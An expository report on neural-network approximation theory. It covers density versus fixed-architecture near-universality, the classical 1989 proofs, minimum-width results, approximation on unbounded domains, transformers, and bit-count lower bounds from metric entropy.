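# When over-parameterised neural networks can approximate every function in a class, and whether trained networks do

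## What does it mean to approximate every function in a class?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or the temperature and pressure of a gas, and computes an output number through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Changing the weights changes the function the network computes, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. Since 1989 mathematicians have proved a series of results, called universal approximation theorems, which show that large enough networks of this kind can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Modern networks are large, and many have more weights than training examples. Whether a particular network can imitate every function in a class and whether training makes it do so are separate questions, and both depend on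 what "imitate" and "class" mean.

### Networks as families of functions

The building block is the neuron. It takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, so that its output is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. In a feedforward network the neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as inputs. Starting from $h_0 = x$, the network computes

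$$h_\ell = \sigma(A_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, D, \qquad f_\theta(x) = a \cdot h_D + c,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together ("weights", for short). The width is the number of neurons in the widest layer. The depth is the number $D$ of hidden layers, those between input and output. Conventions differ here: Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, while Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, counts the input and output as well, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 1 by their count and depth 3 by Yarotsky's.

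The most common activation function in theoretical work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\max(0, z)$. It is zero for negative $z$ and rises with slope 1 for positive $z$. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments. Without an activation function, a network of any depth could only produce straight lines and flat planes, because an affine map of an affine map is again affine. A network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons has $m(d+2)+1$ weights, or 1,201 for 10 inputs and 100 neurons.

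Once a network's architecture (the layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation function) is fixed, only the weights can vary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) therefore treats a network as a parameterised class of functions. The parameterised family is the set of all functions $f_\theta$ that one architecture computes as its weights $\theta$ vary, and the parameter-function map takes $\theta$ to $f_\theta$.

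Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the map from weights to functions is continuous whenever the activation function is, so a small enough change to the weights makes a small change to the function. But many weight settings give the same function. If the output weights are all zero, the other weights can take any value. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Going from functions back to weights is also unstable. Petersen and colleagues construct networks whose outputs shrink uniformly to zero while their slopes grow without limit, and any weights that produce these functions must also grow without limit. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function even when every weight setting for one is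 far from every weight setting for the other. Approximation theory measures the distance between functions rather than between their weights.

### Class, domain, norm and error

"Neural networks can approximate anything" needs more detail before it is a mathematical statement. Hutter points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that a question about density must specify the metric, the domain and the class of functions. A claim about a network of a particular size also needs an error $\varepsilon$.

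The domain matters because a finite ReLU network with one input eventually becomes a straight line in each direction, while $\sin x$ keeps oscillating. Over the whole real line, no such network can approximate $\sin x$ with a worst-case error below 1, which is the error of the constant function zero. On $[0, 100]$, a network with enough neurons can approximate $\sin x$ to within any positive error. Most theorems therefore assume a compact (closed and bounded) domain, such as the unit cube $[0,1]^d$.

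The norm is the measure of error. The uniform norm takes the largest error anywhere on the domain, while the $L^p$ norm averages the $p$-th power of the error. The error can shrink to zero in an $L^p$ norm but not in the uniform norm. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, approximates a step function, equal to 0 up to $x = 0$ and 1 afterwards, with ramps that climb from 0 to 1 over a short distance $\delta$. Each ramp is a network of two ReLU neurons, $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \delta))/\delta$. The area between the ramp and the step is $\delta/2$, so the $L^1$ error vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks. The uniform error stays at 1 however steep the ramp, and no continuous function can bring it below 1/2, because the step function jumps by 1.

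*Abelian Neural Networks (2021)*, which defines both kinds of universality, notes that a small uniform error on a bounded domain implies a small $L^p$ error. The converse is false. An $L^p$ result is often enough for someone who cares about average prediction error, but not for someone who needs a guarantee at every input.

The remaining choice is the class of functions. The class of all continuous functions on $[0,1]$ includes even functions that swing up and down a billion times. A smaller class contains only functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, meaning that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Classes that also bound higher derivatives are smaller still.

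### Density and near-universality

Universal approximation, in the phrase of *On Neural Differential Equations (2022)*, is "what a mathematician would call 'density'". The rational numbers are dense in the real numbers because every real number has rationals arbitrarily close to it. Networks are dense in a space of functions if

$$\text{for every } f \text{ and every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there are a size } m \text{ and weights } \theta \text{ with } \|f - f_\theta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

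The classical theorem establishes this for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, in the uniform norm on a compact domain. The size $m$ comes after $f$ in the statement, so it may depend on $f$. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the theorem does not assert that one fixed $m$ works for all targets. Hutter uses one symbol for the functions that $r$ neurons can compute and another for the union over all $r$. Density is a property of the union, but a trained network has one particular $r$.

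What matters for an actual network is a statement in which the architecture comes first:

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \inf_{\theta} \; \|f - f_\theta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

An architecture is near-universal for a class $\mathcal{F}$ if, for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, some choice of weights approximates that function with error at most $\varepsilon$. The weights may depend on the function, but the architecture must be fixed in advance. "Near-universality" is not an established term, and this report always uses it in this sense, relative to a stated class and a stated $\varepsilon$.

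The idea is standard. Yarotsky defines a network architecture as a network with its weights left unspecified, and proves that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 there is a ReLU architecture "capable of expressing any function" in a certain class with error $\varepsilon$. The class consists of functions on the unit cube whose values and derivatives up to some order are at most 1 in absolute value. Yarotsky treats separately the case where the architecture is tailored to each target function, which can make it smaller. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning (2026)* calls a theorem about a single architecture a "Universal Approximation Theorem", so that name is used for both kinds of result. The two kinds differ in whether the architecture is chosen before or after the target function.

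### A worked example with steps

A simple construction shows the difference. Mukherjee and Talukdar use it as an opening example, as does Sutherland. Let the domain be $[0,1]$ and let the activation function $\sigma$ equal 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. A neuron $\sigma(x - t)$ outputs 1 once $x$ reaches the threshold $t$, and a weighted sum of such neurons is a step function.

Let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$. Set $m = \lceil L/\varepsilon \rceil$, meaning $L/\varepsilon$ rounded up, place thresholds at $t_j = j/m$ for $j = 0, \dots, m-1$, and define

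$$F(x) = f(0)\,\sigma(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \big(f(t_j) - f(t_{j-1})\big)\,\sigma(x - t_j).$$

As $x$ passes each threshold, the network adds the amount by which $f$ has changed since the previous threshold. The sum telescopes, so the output between $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$ is $f(t_j)$. On that interval $x$ is at most $1/m$ from $t_j$, so the error $|f(x) - f(t_j)|$ is at most $L/m \le \varepsilon$ everywhere.

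The steepest slope of $f(x) = \sin(2\pi x)$ is $2\pi \approx 6.28$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the recipe uses $6.28/0.1 = 62.8$ neurons, rounded up to 63. This number is sufficient but not minimal. Giving each step the value of $f$ at its midpoint would halve the error bound, so 32 neurons would be enough. Sutherland also notes that a narrower network suffices if it has no thresholds where the function is nearly flat.

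The 63 thresholds sit at multiples of 1/63 whether the target is the sine or another function, and only the 63 output weights change with the target. The same architecture can therefore approximate every function on $[0,1]$ with Lipschitz constant up to 6.3 to within 0.1, which makes it near-universal for that class at that error.

The same network cannot approximate $\sin(66\pi x)$, which completes 33 full oscillations on the interval and alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ at 66 points. A sum of 63 step neurons has at most 64 flat stretches, even if the thresholds are free to move. Some flat stretch must therefore contain both a peak and a trough, and any constant is at least 1 away from one of them. In the uniform norm, no choice of weights does better than outputting zero everywhere. A larger network can approximate this function (the recipe uses 2,074 neurons), but it fails in the same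 way on a faster oscillation. Each sine in the sequence has a network that approximates it, as density requires, but no fixed number of step neurons is enough for all of them.

### What bounded weights rule out

This failure extends beyond steps. Suppose the activation function is continuous, the domain is compact and no weight may exceed a bound $C$ in absolute value. The permitted weight settings then form a closed, bounded region of a finite-dimensional space. Petersen and colleagues use the continuity of the map from weights to functions to show that the resulting functions form a compact set. For any radius, finitely many balls of that radius therefore cover the set, where a ball contains all functions within that distance of a central function.

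Suppose such a network is near-universal for a class $\mathcal{F}$ with error $\varepsilon$. Finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the network's functions, and every member of $\mathcal{F}$ lies within about $\varepsilon$ of one of those functions, so finitely many balls of radius slightly more than $2\varepsilon$ cover $\mathcal{F}$. The network therefore cannot be near-universal with error $\varepsilon$ for a class that needs infinitely many balls of that radius. The functions $\sin(2\pi k x)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ form such a class when the radius is less than 1/2, because any two of them differ by at least 1 somewhere on $[0,1]$ and so cannot lie in the same ball.

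Conversely, if finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ cover a class of continuous functions, density implies that a single architecture is near-universal for the whole class with error $\varepsilon$. For each ball, there is a network within $\varepsilon/2$ of its centre, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of every function in the ball. If these networks have one hidden layer, the largest can compute whatever the smaller ones compute by giving its spare neurons output weight zero. The argument gives no useful estimate of the network's size, which depends on how many balls are needed to cover the class. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the metric entropy of the class.

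The bound on the weights limits how accurate the ramps above can be. An $L^1$ error of 0.01 requires $\delta = 0.02$ and hence a slope of 50, and each further halving of the error doubles the slope. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that if a target has no best approximation within the family, the weights of networks that approximate it ever more closely must grow without limit. Removing the bound does not let a ReLU network of fixed size reach arbitrary accuracy, because, as *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy (2026)* points out, its size must grow as the error shrinks. With special activation functions, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function, but *Structure of universal formulas (2023)* notes that this requires allowing its parameters unbounded precision or magnitude.

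### Fitting data, and three sources of error

So far we have assumed that the target function is fully known. In practice, a network is trained on only $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of it, often with noise in the labels $y_i$. A network is over-parameterised if it has more adjustable weights than training examples. It interpolates if it fits every training example exactly.

Near-interpolation falls between interpolation and an ordinary loose fit. In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) define it for linear regression as a mean squared training error that is positive but smaller than the variance of the label noise. If that variance is 0.04, even the true function would have a training error of about 0.04, so a model with a training error of 0.01 has fitted some of the noise. Wang and colleagues note that common practices such as stopping training early produce such models.

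Hutter calls interpolation harder than approximation in one respect, because it requires exact values at the data points, and easier in another, because it requires nothing elsewhere. A network can therefore fit every example and still be far from the target between them. For example, the sine with 33 oscillations, $\sin(66\pi x)$, is zero at the 33 points $0, 1/33, \dots, 32/33$, so samples taken there without noise all have the label zero. These evenly spaced points are a deliberately unfavourable choice. A network of 2,079 step neurons with thresholds at multiples of 1/2,079 is heavily over-parameterised for this data, and the staircase recipe gives it weights that fit all 33 examples exactly and stay within 0.1 of the target everywhere. Setting all the weights to zero also fits the examples exactly, but misses the target by as much as 1.

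Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard way to keep such failures apart. Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of $f$ on fresh data, $f^*$ for the best possible predictor, $f_{\mathcal{N}}$ for the best function in the network's family, $f_n$ for the member of the family with the smallest loss on the training set, and $\tilde f_n$ for the function that training actually returns. Then, averaged over random training sets,

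$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{N}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal{N}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimisation error from imperfect training. Optimisation error can be negative, because the network $f_n$ that performs best on the training set may not perform best on fresh data.

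Near-universality limits only the approximation error. With squared loss, the excess loss of a function is its mean squared distance from $f^*$, so an architecture that is near-universal with uniform error 0.1 has an approximation error of at most 0.01 for every $f^*$ in the class. Enlarging the family lowers the approximation error but, in the classical account that Bottou and Bousquet follow, raises the estimation error.

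Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that $f_n$ is unique, but this can fail for over-parameterised networks. In the example with 33 samples, the staircase and the all-zero network both have zero training loss. If inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the expected squared loss is below 0.01 for the staircase and 1/2 for the all-zero network. The approximation error is the same small number for both, and an optimiser has no training loss left to remove from either, so the entire difference counts as estimation error. The training procedure determines which of the two functions one ends up with.

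## Why can neural networks approximate any continuous function?

The staircase of step neurons works for functions of one input. Functions of several inputs are harder to approximate because a neuron $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ is constant in every direction perpendicular to $w$. Its graph is a cliff that runs across the whole domain, and it is not obvious that a sum of cliffs can form a single isolated hill. In 1989, three separate papers proved that such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The best known of the three proofs is in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989).

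### Cybenko's proof

A function $\sigma$ is sigmoidal if $\sigma(t)$ tends to 0 as $t \to -\infty$ and to 1 as $t \to +\infty$. Cybenko proves by contradiction that, for any continuous sigmoidal activation function, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on the cube $[0,1]^d$ arbitrarily closely in the uniform norm.

Let $S$ be the set of all functions that one-hidden-layer networks with any number of neurons compute. Sums and multiples of these networks are also networks, so $S$ is a linear space. Suppose $S$ is not dense, meaning that some continuous function lies at a positive distance from it. In three-dimensional space, a plane through the origin has a non-zero vector perpendicular to everything in it. Similarly, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a bounded linear map $L$ from continuous functions to numbers that is zero on all of $S$ but not zero everywhere.

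The Riesz representation theorem gives $L$ a concrete form. It is integration against a signed measure $\mu$, which is a way of spreading positive and negative mass over the cube. Each single neuron belongs to $S$, so

$$\int_{[0,1]^d} \sigma(w \cdot x + b)\, d\mu(x) = 0 \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } b.$$

Cybenko now sharpens the neurons. Multiply the weights and bias by a growing factor $\lambda$ and add a constant $\varphi$. As $\lambda \to \infty$, the neuron $\sigma(\lambda(w \cdot x + b) + \varphi)$ tends to 1 on the half-space $H$ where $w \cdot x + b > 0$, to 0 on the opposite side, and to $\sigma(\varphi)$ on the boundary plane $P$ between them. The integral is zero for every $\lambda$, and because $\sigma$ is bounded it stays zero in the limit:

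$$\mu(H) + \sigma(\varphi)\,\mu(P) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \varphi.$$

Letting $\varphi \to -\infty$ gives $\mu(H) = 0$, and letting $\varphi \to +\infty$ then gives $\mu(P) = 0$. Every half-space therefore has measure zero.

If $\mu$ had only positive mass, it would have to be zero, because some half-space contains the entire cube. With signed mass, positive and negative parts might cancel in every half-space. To rule this out, we fix $w$ and consider the points of the cube where $w \cdot x$ lies in a given interval. These points form a slab, which is the difference of two half-spaces, so every slab has measure zero and every staircase function of $w \cdot x$ integrates to zero. Since $w \cdot x$ is bounded on the cube, staircases can approximate $\cos(w \cdot x)$ and $\sin(w \cdot x)$ as closely as we like, so these also integrate to zero for every $w$. Their integrals make up the Fourier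 transform of $\mu$, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that vanishes everywhere. So $\mu = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $L$.

The published proof had a flaw in this last part. Cybenko (1992), in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, a short correction under the original title, credited Raymond Melton with finding an error and supplying a repair, but did not spell out the error. The probable culprit is a claim that staircases can approximate every bounded function on the whole real line. They cannot, since a staircase with finitely many steps is eventually constant and a cosine is not. The bounded range of $w \cdot x$ avoids the problem, and the theorem stands. (Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat the claim about the whole line in their 2026 write-up.)

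Cybenko's proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't give the weights or the number of neurons needed. He suspected that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms".

### Two other proofs from 1989

*On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (Funahashi, 1989) gives a more constructive proof. It starts from a formula by Irie and Miyake that writes a function as an integral over infinitely many neurons, with coefficients taken from the function's Fourier transform. The formula needs an activation function whose total integral is finite, but a sigmoid's is infinite because it stays near 1 for all large inputs. Funahashi therefore subtracts one shifted copy of the sigmoid from another, $\sigma(t + \alpha) - \sigma(t - \alpha)$, which leaves a bump with a finite integral. Cutting off the formula's integral at finite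 limits and approximating it with a finite sum then gives an ordinary network, in which each term of the sum is a pair of neurons.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Roughly, a family of continuous functions is dense if it is closed under addition and multiplication, contains the constants and, for any two points, includes a function that takes different values at them. The product of two neurons is not a neuron, so they first proved density for networks that may multiply their neurons' outputs. They then removed the multiplications using cosines, for which $\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b)$ turns a product into a sum. Unlike Cybenko's theorem, theirs requires the activation function to be non-decreasing, but it allows jumps, so it covers step neurons with any number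 of inputs.

Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. "Inadequate learning" here has to include both estimation error and optimisation error.

### Which activation functions work

Cybenko's theorem applies to pairs of ReLU neurons because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ is sigmoidal, although ReLU itself is unbounded and therefore not sigmoidal. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that one-hidden-layer networks with a continuous activation function are dense, in the uniform norm on every compact domain, exactly when the activation function is not a polynomial. Their theorem therefore covers ReLU directly, and it also allows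 many discontinuous activation functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that a 1999 survey by Pinkus traces the result to work by Schwartz in 1944.

It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If $\sigma$ has degree $k$, then $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the inputs, and so is any sum of such neurons. A million neurons with $\sigma(z) = z^2$ and one input still compute only a quadratic. In this case one can write down the measure that Cybenko's argument rules out for sigmoids. For a function $f$ on $[0,1]$, let

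$$L(f) = f(0) - 3f(\tfrac13) + 3f(\tfrac23) - f(1).$$

This is zero for every quadratic, hence for every network of this kind, but $L(x^3) = -2/9$. The coefficients of $L$ have absolute values that add up to 8, so changing a function by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $L$ by at most $8\varepsilon$. Every such network must therefore miss $x^3$ by at least $(2/9)/8 = 1/36$ somewhere on the interval. (The best quadratic misses it by $1/32$.)

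For the other direction, Leshno and colleagues begin by reducing the problem to one input. Sums of functions of the form $g(a \cdot x)$ are dense among continuous functions of $d$ inputs, so it is enough to approximate each one-variable function $g$. Suppose $\sigma$ is smooth. The difference quotient

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x + b) - \sigma(wx + b)}{h}$$

is a network with two neurons, and as $h$ shrinks it tends to $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. Differentiating $k$ times with respect to $w$ and then setting $w = 0$ gives $x^k \sigma^{(k)}(b)$. As $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, for each $k$ there is a bias $b$ at which the $k$-th derivative is not zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's classical theorem every continuous function on a bounded interval.

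For example, with $\sigma(t) = e^t$, the three-neuron network $(e^{hx} - 2 + e^{-hx})/h^2$ approximates $x^2$. With $h = 0.1$, it matches $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ to within about 0.0008, using output weights of 100, $-200$ and 100. The error shrinks like $h^2$ while the weights grow like $1/h^2$, so halving the error doubles the weights.

ReLU has a corner, so it is not smooth. Leshno and colleagues therefore average many slightly shifted copies of $\sigma$, which rounds off corners and jumps. The average is a limit of networks, so the argument for smooth activations applies to it unless it is a polynomial. A further argument shows that if every such average were a polynomial, their degrees would share a common bound and $\sigma$ would itself be a polynomial.

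The bias is essential in general. Leshno and colleagues give the example of $\sigma(x) = \sin x$ without biases. Every network $g$ is then an odd function, with $g(-x) = -g(x)$, so $g(0) = 0$ and $g$ differs from $\cos x$ by 1 at the origin.

### Deep and narrow networks

So far we have gained accuracy by widening a single layer. We can also fix the width and add layers, but if the width is below a certain minimum, no depth is enough to approximate every continuous function.

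No ReLU network with $d$ inputs, one output and $d$ neurons in each hidden layer can approximate the distance from the origin, $f(x) = |x|$, on the ball of radius 1 with a uniform error below $1/2$. The constant function $1/2$ already achieves this error. The proof starts by making the hidden layers invertible. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) shows that an arbitrarily small change to the weights gives every weight matrix full rank. Tilting the flat half of the ReLU very slightly makes the activation function invertible too. Both changes can be small enough that the network's output barely changes on the ball.

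The hidden layers now form a continuous map $\Phi$ of $d$-dimensional space onto itself, with a continuous inverse, and the output is $g(x) = a \cdot \Phi(x) + c$. For $d \ge 2$, the points where $g$ takes a given value are those that $\Phi$ sends to a hyperplane, so they form one connected sheet that extends to infinity. If $g$ were within less than $1/2$ of the target, it would be below $1/2$ at the centre of the ball and above $1/2$ everywhere on its surface. But the sheet of points where $g$ equals its value at the centre must cross the surface, where $g$ is larger, which is a contradiction. For $d = 1$, $g$ is monotone, so it cannot be larger at both ends of the interval than at the centre, and it fails to approximate $|x|$.

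Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024) use an argument of this type in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*. They prove that when a network has no more outputs than inputs, uniform approximation requires width at least $d_x + 1$ for every monotone activation function with a finite Lipschitz constant, where $d_x$ is the number of inputs.

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives a more visual example of why depth cannot always make up for a lack of width. Suppose a network of width 3 has to send two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space to opposite sides of a plane. An invertible layer cannot unlink the rings, and neither can a monotone activation function unless it makes them collide. A layer that flattens space forces them to intersect. Adding more of these layers therefore does not help, but adding a fourth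 dimension or any means of folding space does. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes folding possible through $|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Ren and Lim show that non-monotone activation functions can also unlink the rings.

A deep ReLU network with $d$ inputs can approximate any continuous real-valued function on $[0,1]^d$ with only $d + 1$ neurons per layer. A width of $d + 2$ is enough to compute a wide one-hidden-layer network one neuron at a time. In each layer, $d$ neurons carry the inputs forward, which a ReLU leaves unchanged because they lie in $[0,1]$. One neuron computes the next neuron of the wide network, and another keeps the running total. In 2017, Hanin and Sellke reduced the width to $d + 1$ by approximating the target with a long sequence of maxima and minima of affine functions. If $y$ is the current value and $\ell(x)$ the next affine function,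 then $\max(y, \ell(x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - \ell(x)) + \ell(x)$. A single neuron computes the ReLU term, and the next layer adds $\ell(x)$ using the inputs carried forward.

The minimum width is smaller if only the $L^p$ error has to be small. In the example with $|x|$, the sheet must still leave the centre, but it can do so through a channel so thin that the errors inside it add almost nothing to the average. This reduction in width is not possible on the whole of $\mathbb{R}^d$. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions, and a non-zero affine function on an unbounded region has an infinite integral. The network must therefore be zero outside some bounded set for the $L^p$ distance to be finite. By the argument about sheets, a network of width $d$ with this property is zero everywhere. The known minimum widths for ReLU, with $d_x$ inputs and $d_y$ outputs, are as follows.

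| Error and domain | Minimum width for ReLU |
|---|---|
| Uniform, compact domain, one output | $d_x + 1$ |
| Uniform, compact domain, several outputs | between $d_x + 1$ and $d_x + d_y$ |
| $L^p$, unit cube | $\max\{d_x, d_y, 2\}$ |
| $L^p$, all of $\mathbb{R}^{d_x}$ | $\max\{d_x + 1, d_y\}$ |

Kim and colleagues determined the minimum width for the cube in 2024, for ReLU and several related activation functions. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to every analytic activation function that is not affine, although the case of one input and one output remains partly open for non-monotone activation functions. The extension includes $z^2$, which is consistent with the result of Leshno and colleagues because composing polynomials raises the degree, so networks of unlimited depth have no fixed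 degree. For uniform error, Yang and colleagues proved that the minimum width is between $d_x + 1$ and $d_x + d_y$ for leaky ReLU, ELU, Softplus and other variants. These bounds are equal when there is one output, but for ten inputs and ten outputs they are 11 and 20.

Some of these narrow constructions require high numerical precision. Rochau and colleagues follow a coding scheme by Park and colleagues to pass all the inputs through a layer with a single neuron. The network rounds each input, combines the digits into one number and later decodes that number into the outputs. Ten inputs with three decimal digits each require a 30-digit number, about twice as many digits as standard double-precision arithmetic holds.

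### Where density fails

All the uniform results above assume a bounded domain. van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on $\mathbb{R}^d$. Neither sigmoid nor ReLU networks can uniformly approximate $\sin x$ or $e^x$ over the whole real line. The usual theorems allow the error to grow exponentially or faster outside the bounded domain.

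Van Nuland proves that one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function that tends to zero at infinity, uniformly over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. This is surprising because, with two or more inputs, every neuron is constant along whole lines, and no non-zero one-hidden-layer network tends to zero in all directions. For two inputs, the construction rotates a bump-shaped ridge of height 1 through $N$ equally spaced angles and adds the copies, each with weight $2\pi/N$. All the ridges overlap at the origin, where the weighted copies add up to about 6.28. Far from the origin, the ridges spread apart, so at most two are non-zero at any point. With $N = 1{,}024$, the output there is at most $4\pi/1{,}024 \approx 0.012$, and adding more angles brings it as close to zero as required.

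On the unbounded plane, two hidden layers can approximate functions that one cannot. Van Nuland's examples include a smoothed AND function, which is near 1 when both inputs are large and positive and near 0 when either is large and negative. Very far from the origin, a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network's outputs at two opposite points have almost the same sum whichever pair we choose, because each neuron that depends on the input is near 1 at one point and near 0 at the other. For the AND function, this sum is 1 along one diagonal and 0 along the other. The network must therefore be wrong by at least $1/4$ somewhere, however many neurons it has. This obstacle does not arise on a bounded square.

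### Transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, maps a sequence of vectors, called tokens, to another sequence. It alternates between applying the same feedforward network to each token separately and mixing the tokens through attention. Attention gives each token a weighted average of the others' contents, with weights that depend on the tokens. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as a discretised consensus algorithm, in which the members of a group repeatedly average their states.

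Without information about position, a transformer of this kind cannot approximate every continuous map on sequences, because reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. For example, the map that copies the first token to every position sends $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. If the transformer sends $(0,1)$ to $(u,v)$, it must send $(1,0)$ to $(v,u)$, so $u$ and $v$ would each have to be near both 0 and 1. The error is therefore at least $1/2$ on at least one of the two inputs. Practical transformers avoid this problem by adding a position code to each token.

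With position codes, density follows from the one-hidden-layer theorem. The sequence length $n$ is fixed, and each token $x_i$ consists of $d$ numbers in $[0,1]$.

- The feedforward network reads a token and its position $i$, and writes the token into the $i$-th of $n$ empty blocks. This is a continuous function on a compact set, so a wide enough hidden layer approximates it.
- Attention with equal weights averages the results, after which every token contains $(x_1, \dots, x_n)/n$, the whole sequence.
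- A second feedforward network reads this sequence and the token's own position, and approximates the output that the target requires there.

The later operations are continuous, so small errors in the first one stay small. The argument leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. One round of mixing is enough, but each token must have room for about $nd$ numbers, or 100,000 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens with 100 numbers each. A narrower transformer can gather the sequence over several layers, which requires more depth, or pack many values into the digits of one number, which requires more precision. Ren and Lim show that attention is not subject to the restriction on narrow feedforward networks with monotone activations, using a two-token construction that unlinks the rings.

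The argument assumes exact arithmetic. If the machine keeps 10 binary digits after the point, every entry of the average rounds to zero once the sequence is longer than 2,048 tokens, unless the first network scales the entries up. Rounding the inputs also limits how small the error can be, because the transformer must give the same output for any two inputs that round to the same numbers.

Approximation can fail on sequences of unlimited length even with exact arithmetic, much as it can for feedforward networks on an unbounded domain. If a transformer's weights are fixed and its tokens and position codes are bounded, its attention scores lie between some $-B$ and $B$, so no token in a sequence of length $n$ receives an attention weight above $e^{2B}/n$. As $n$ grows, the effect of changing one token on the output at every other position shrinks to zero. If the target at every position is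 the largest value in the sequence, changing one token from 0 to 1 in a sequence of zeros changes the target from 0 to 1 everywhere, but the transformer's output at the other positions barely changes. For long enough sequences, its error on at least one of the two sequences is therefore arbitrarily close to $1/2$ or larger.

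## How large must a network be to cover a whole class?

A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, 32 in the common single-precision format. A network with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ weight settings, so it computes at most $2^{bP}$ different functions. If it is near-universal for a class with error $\varepsilon$, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around those functions cover the class. Covering the class takes at least $2^{H(\varepsilon)}$ balls, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the metric entropy, and therefore

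$$bP \ge H(\varepsilon).$$

This bound does not depend on the activation function, the depth or the training method. Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, states the same limit for every approximation method a computer can run, since any such method must encode the target function as a string of bits and decode it back into a function.

### The cost of dimension

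For Lipschitz functions, we can bound the metric entropy from below by building many functions that are far apart. Consider the functions on $[0,1]^d$ whose output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one input. Cut the cube into $K^d$ small cubes of side $1/K$. On each small cube put a pyramid that rises with slope $L$ from zero at the faces to height $h = L/(2K)$ at the centre, or the same pyramid upside down. Every pattern of ups and downs gives a member of the class, so there are $2^{K^d}$ of them. Two different patterns disagree on some small cube and differ by $2h$ at its centre, so no ball of radius less than $h$ contains both. Hence

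$$H(\varepsilon) \ge K^d \quad \text{whenever } \varepsilon < \frac{L}{2K},$$

which is roughly $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ bits.

Take $L = 6.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as in the staircase example. Then $K = 31$ is allowed, because $6.3/62 \approx 0.102$. With one input, the bound is 31 bits, less than a single 32-bit weight holds. With ten inputs, it is $31^{10} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or about 26 trillion weights. This is close to sufficient. A table with one value for each of $32^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$ small cubes has an error below 0.1. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a ReLU network with two hidden layers that approximates such a table with a small $L^1$ error, using a number of neurons proportional to the number of cubes.

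The bound depends strongly on $L/\varepsilon$ because the exponent acts on that ratio. For $L = 1$ and the same error, the bound for ten inputs drops to $4^{10}$, about a million bits. But for an image with 1,000 pixels, even a large allowed error requires too many bits. A constant function can guarantee an error of $L/2$, and reducing that to just below $L/4$ takes at least $2^{1000}$ bits.

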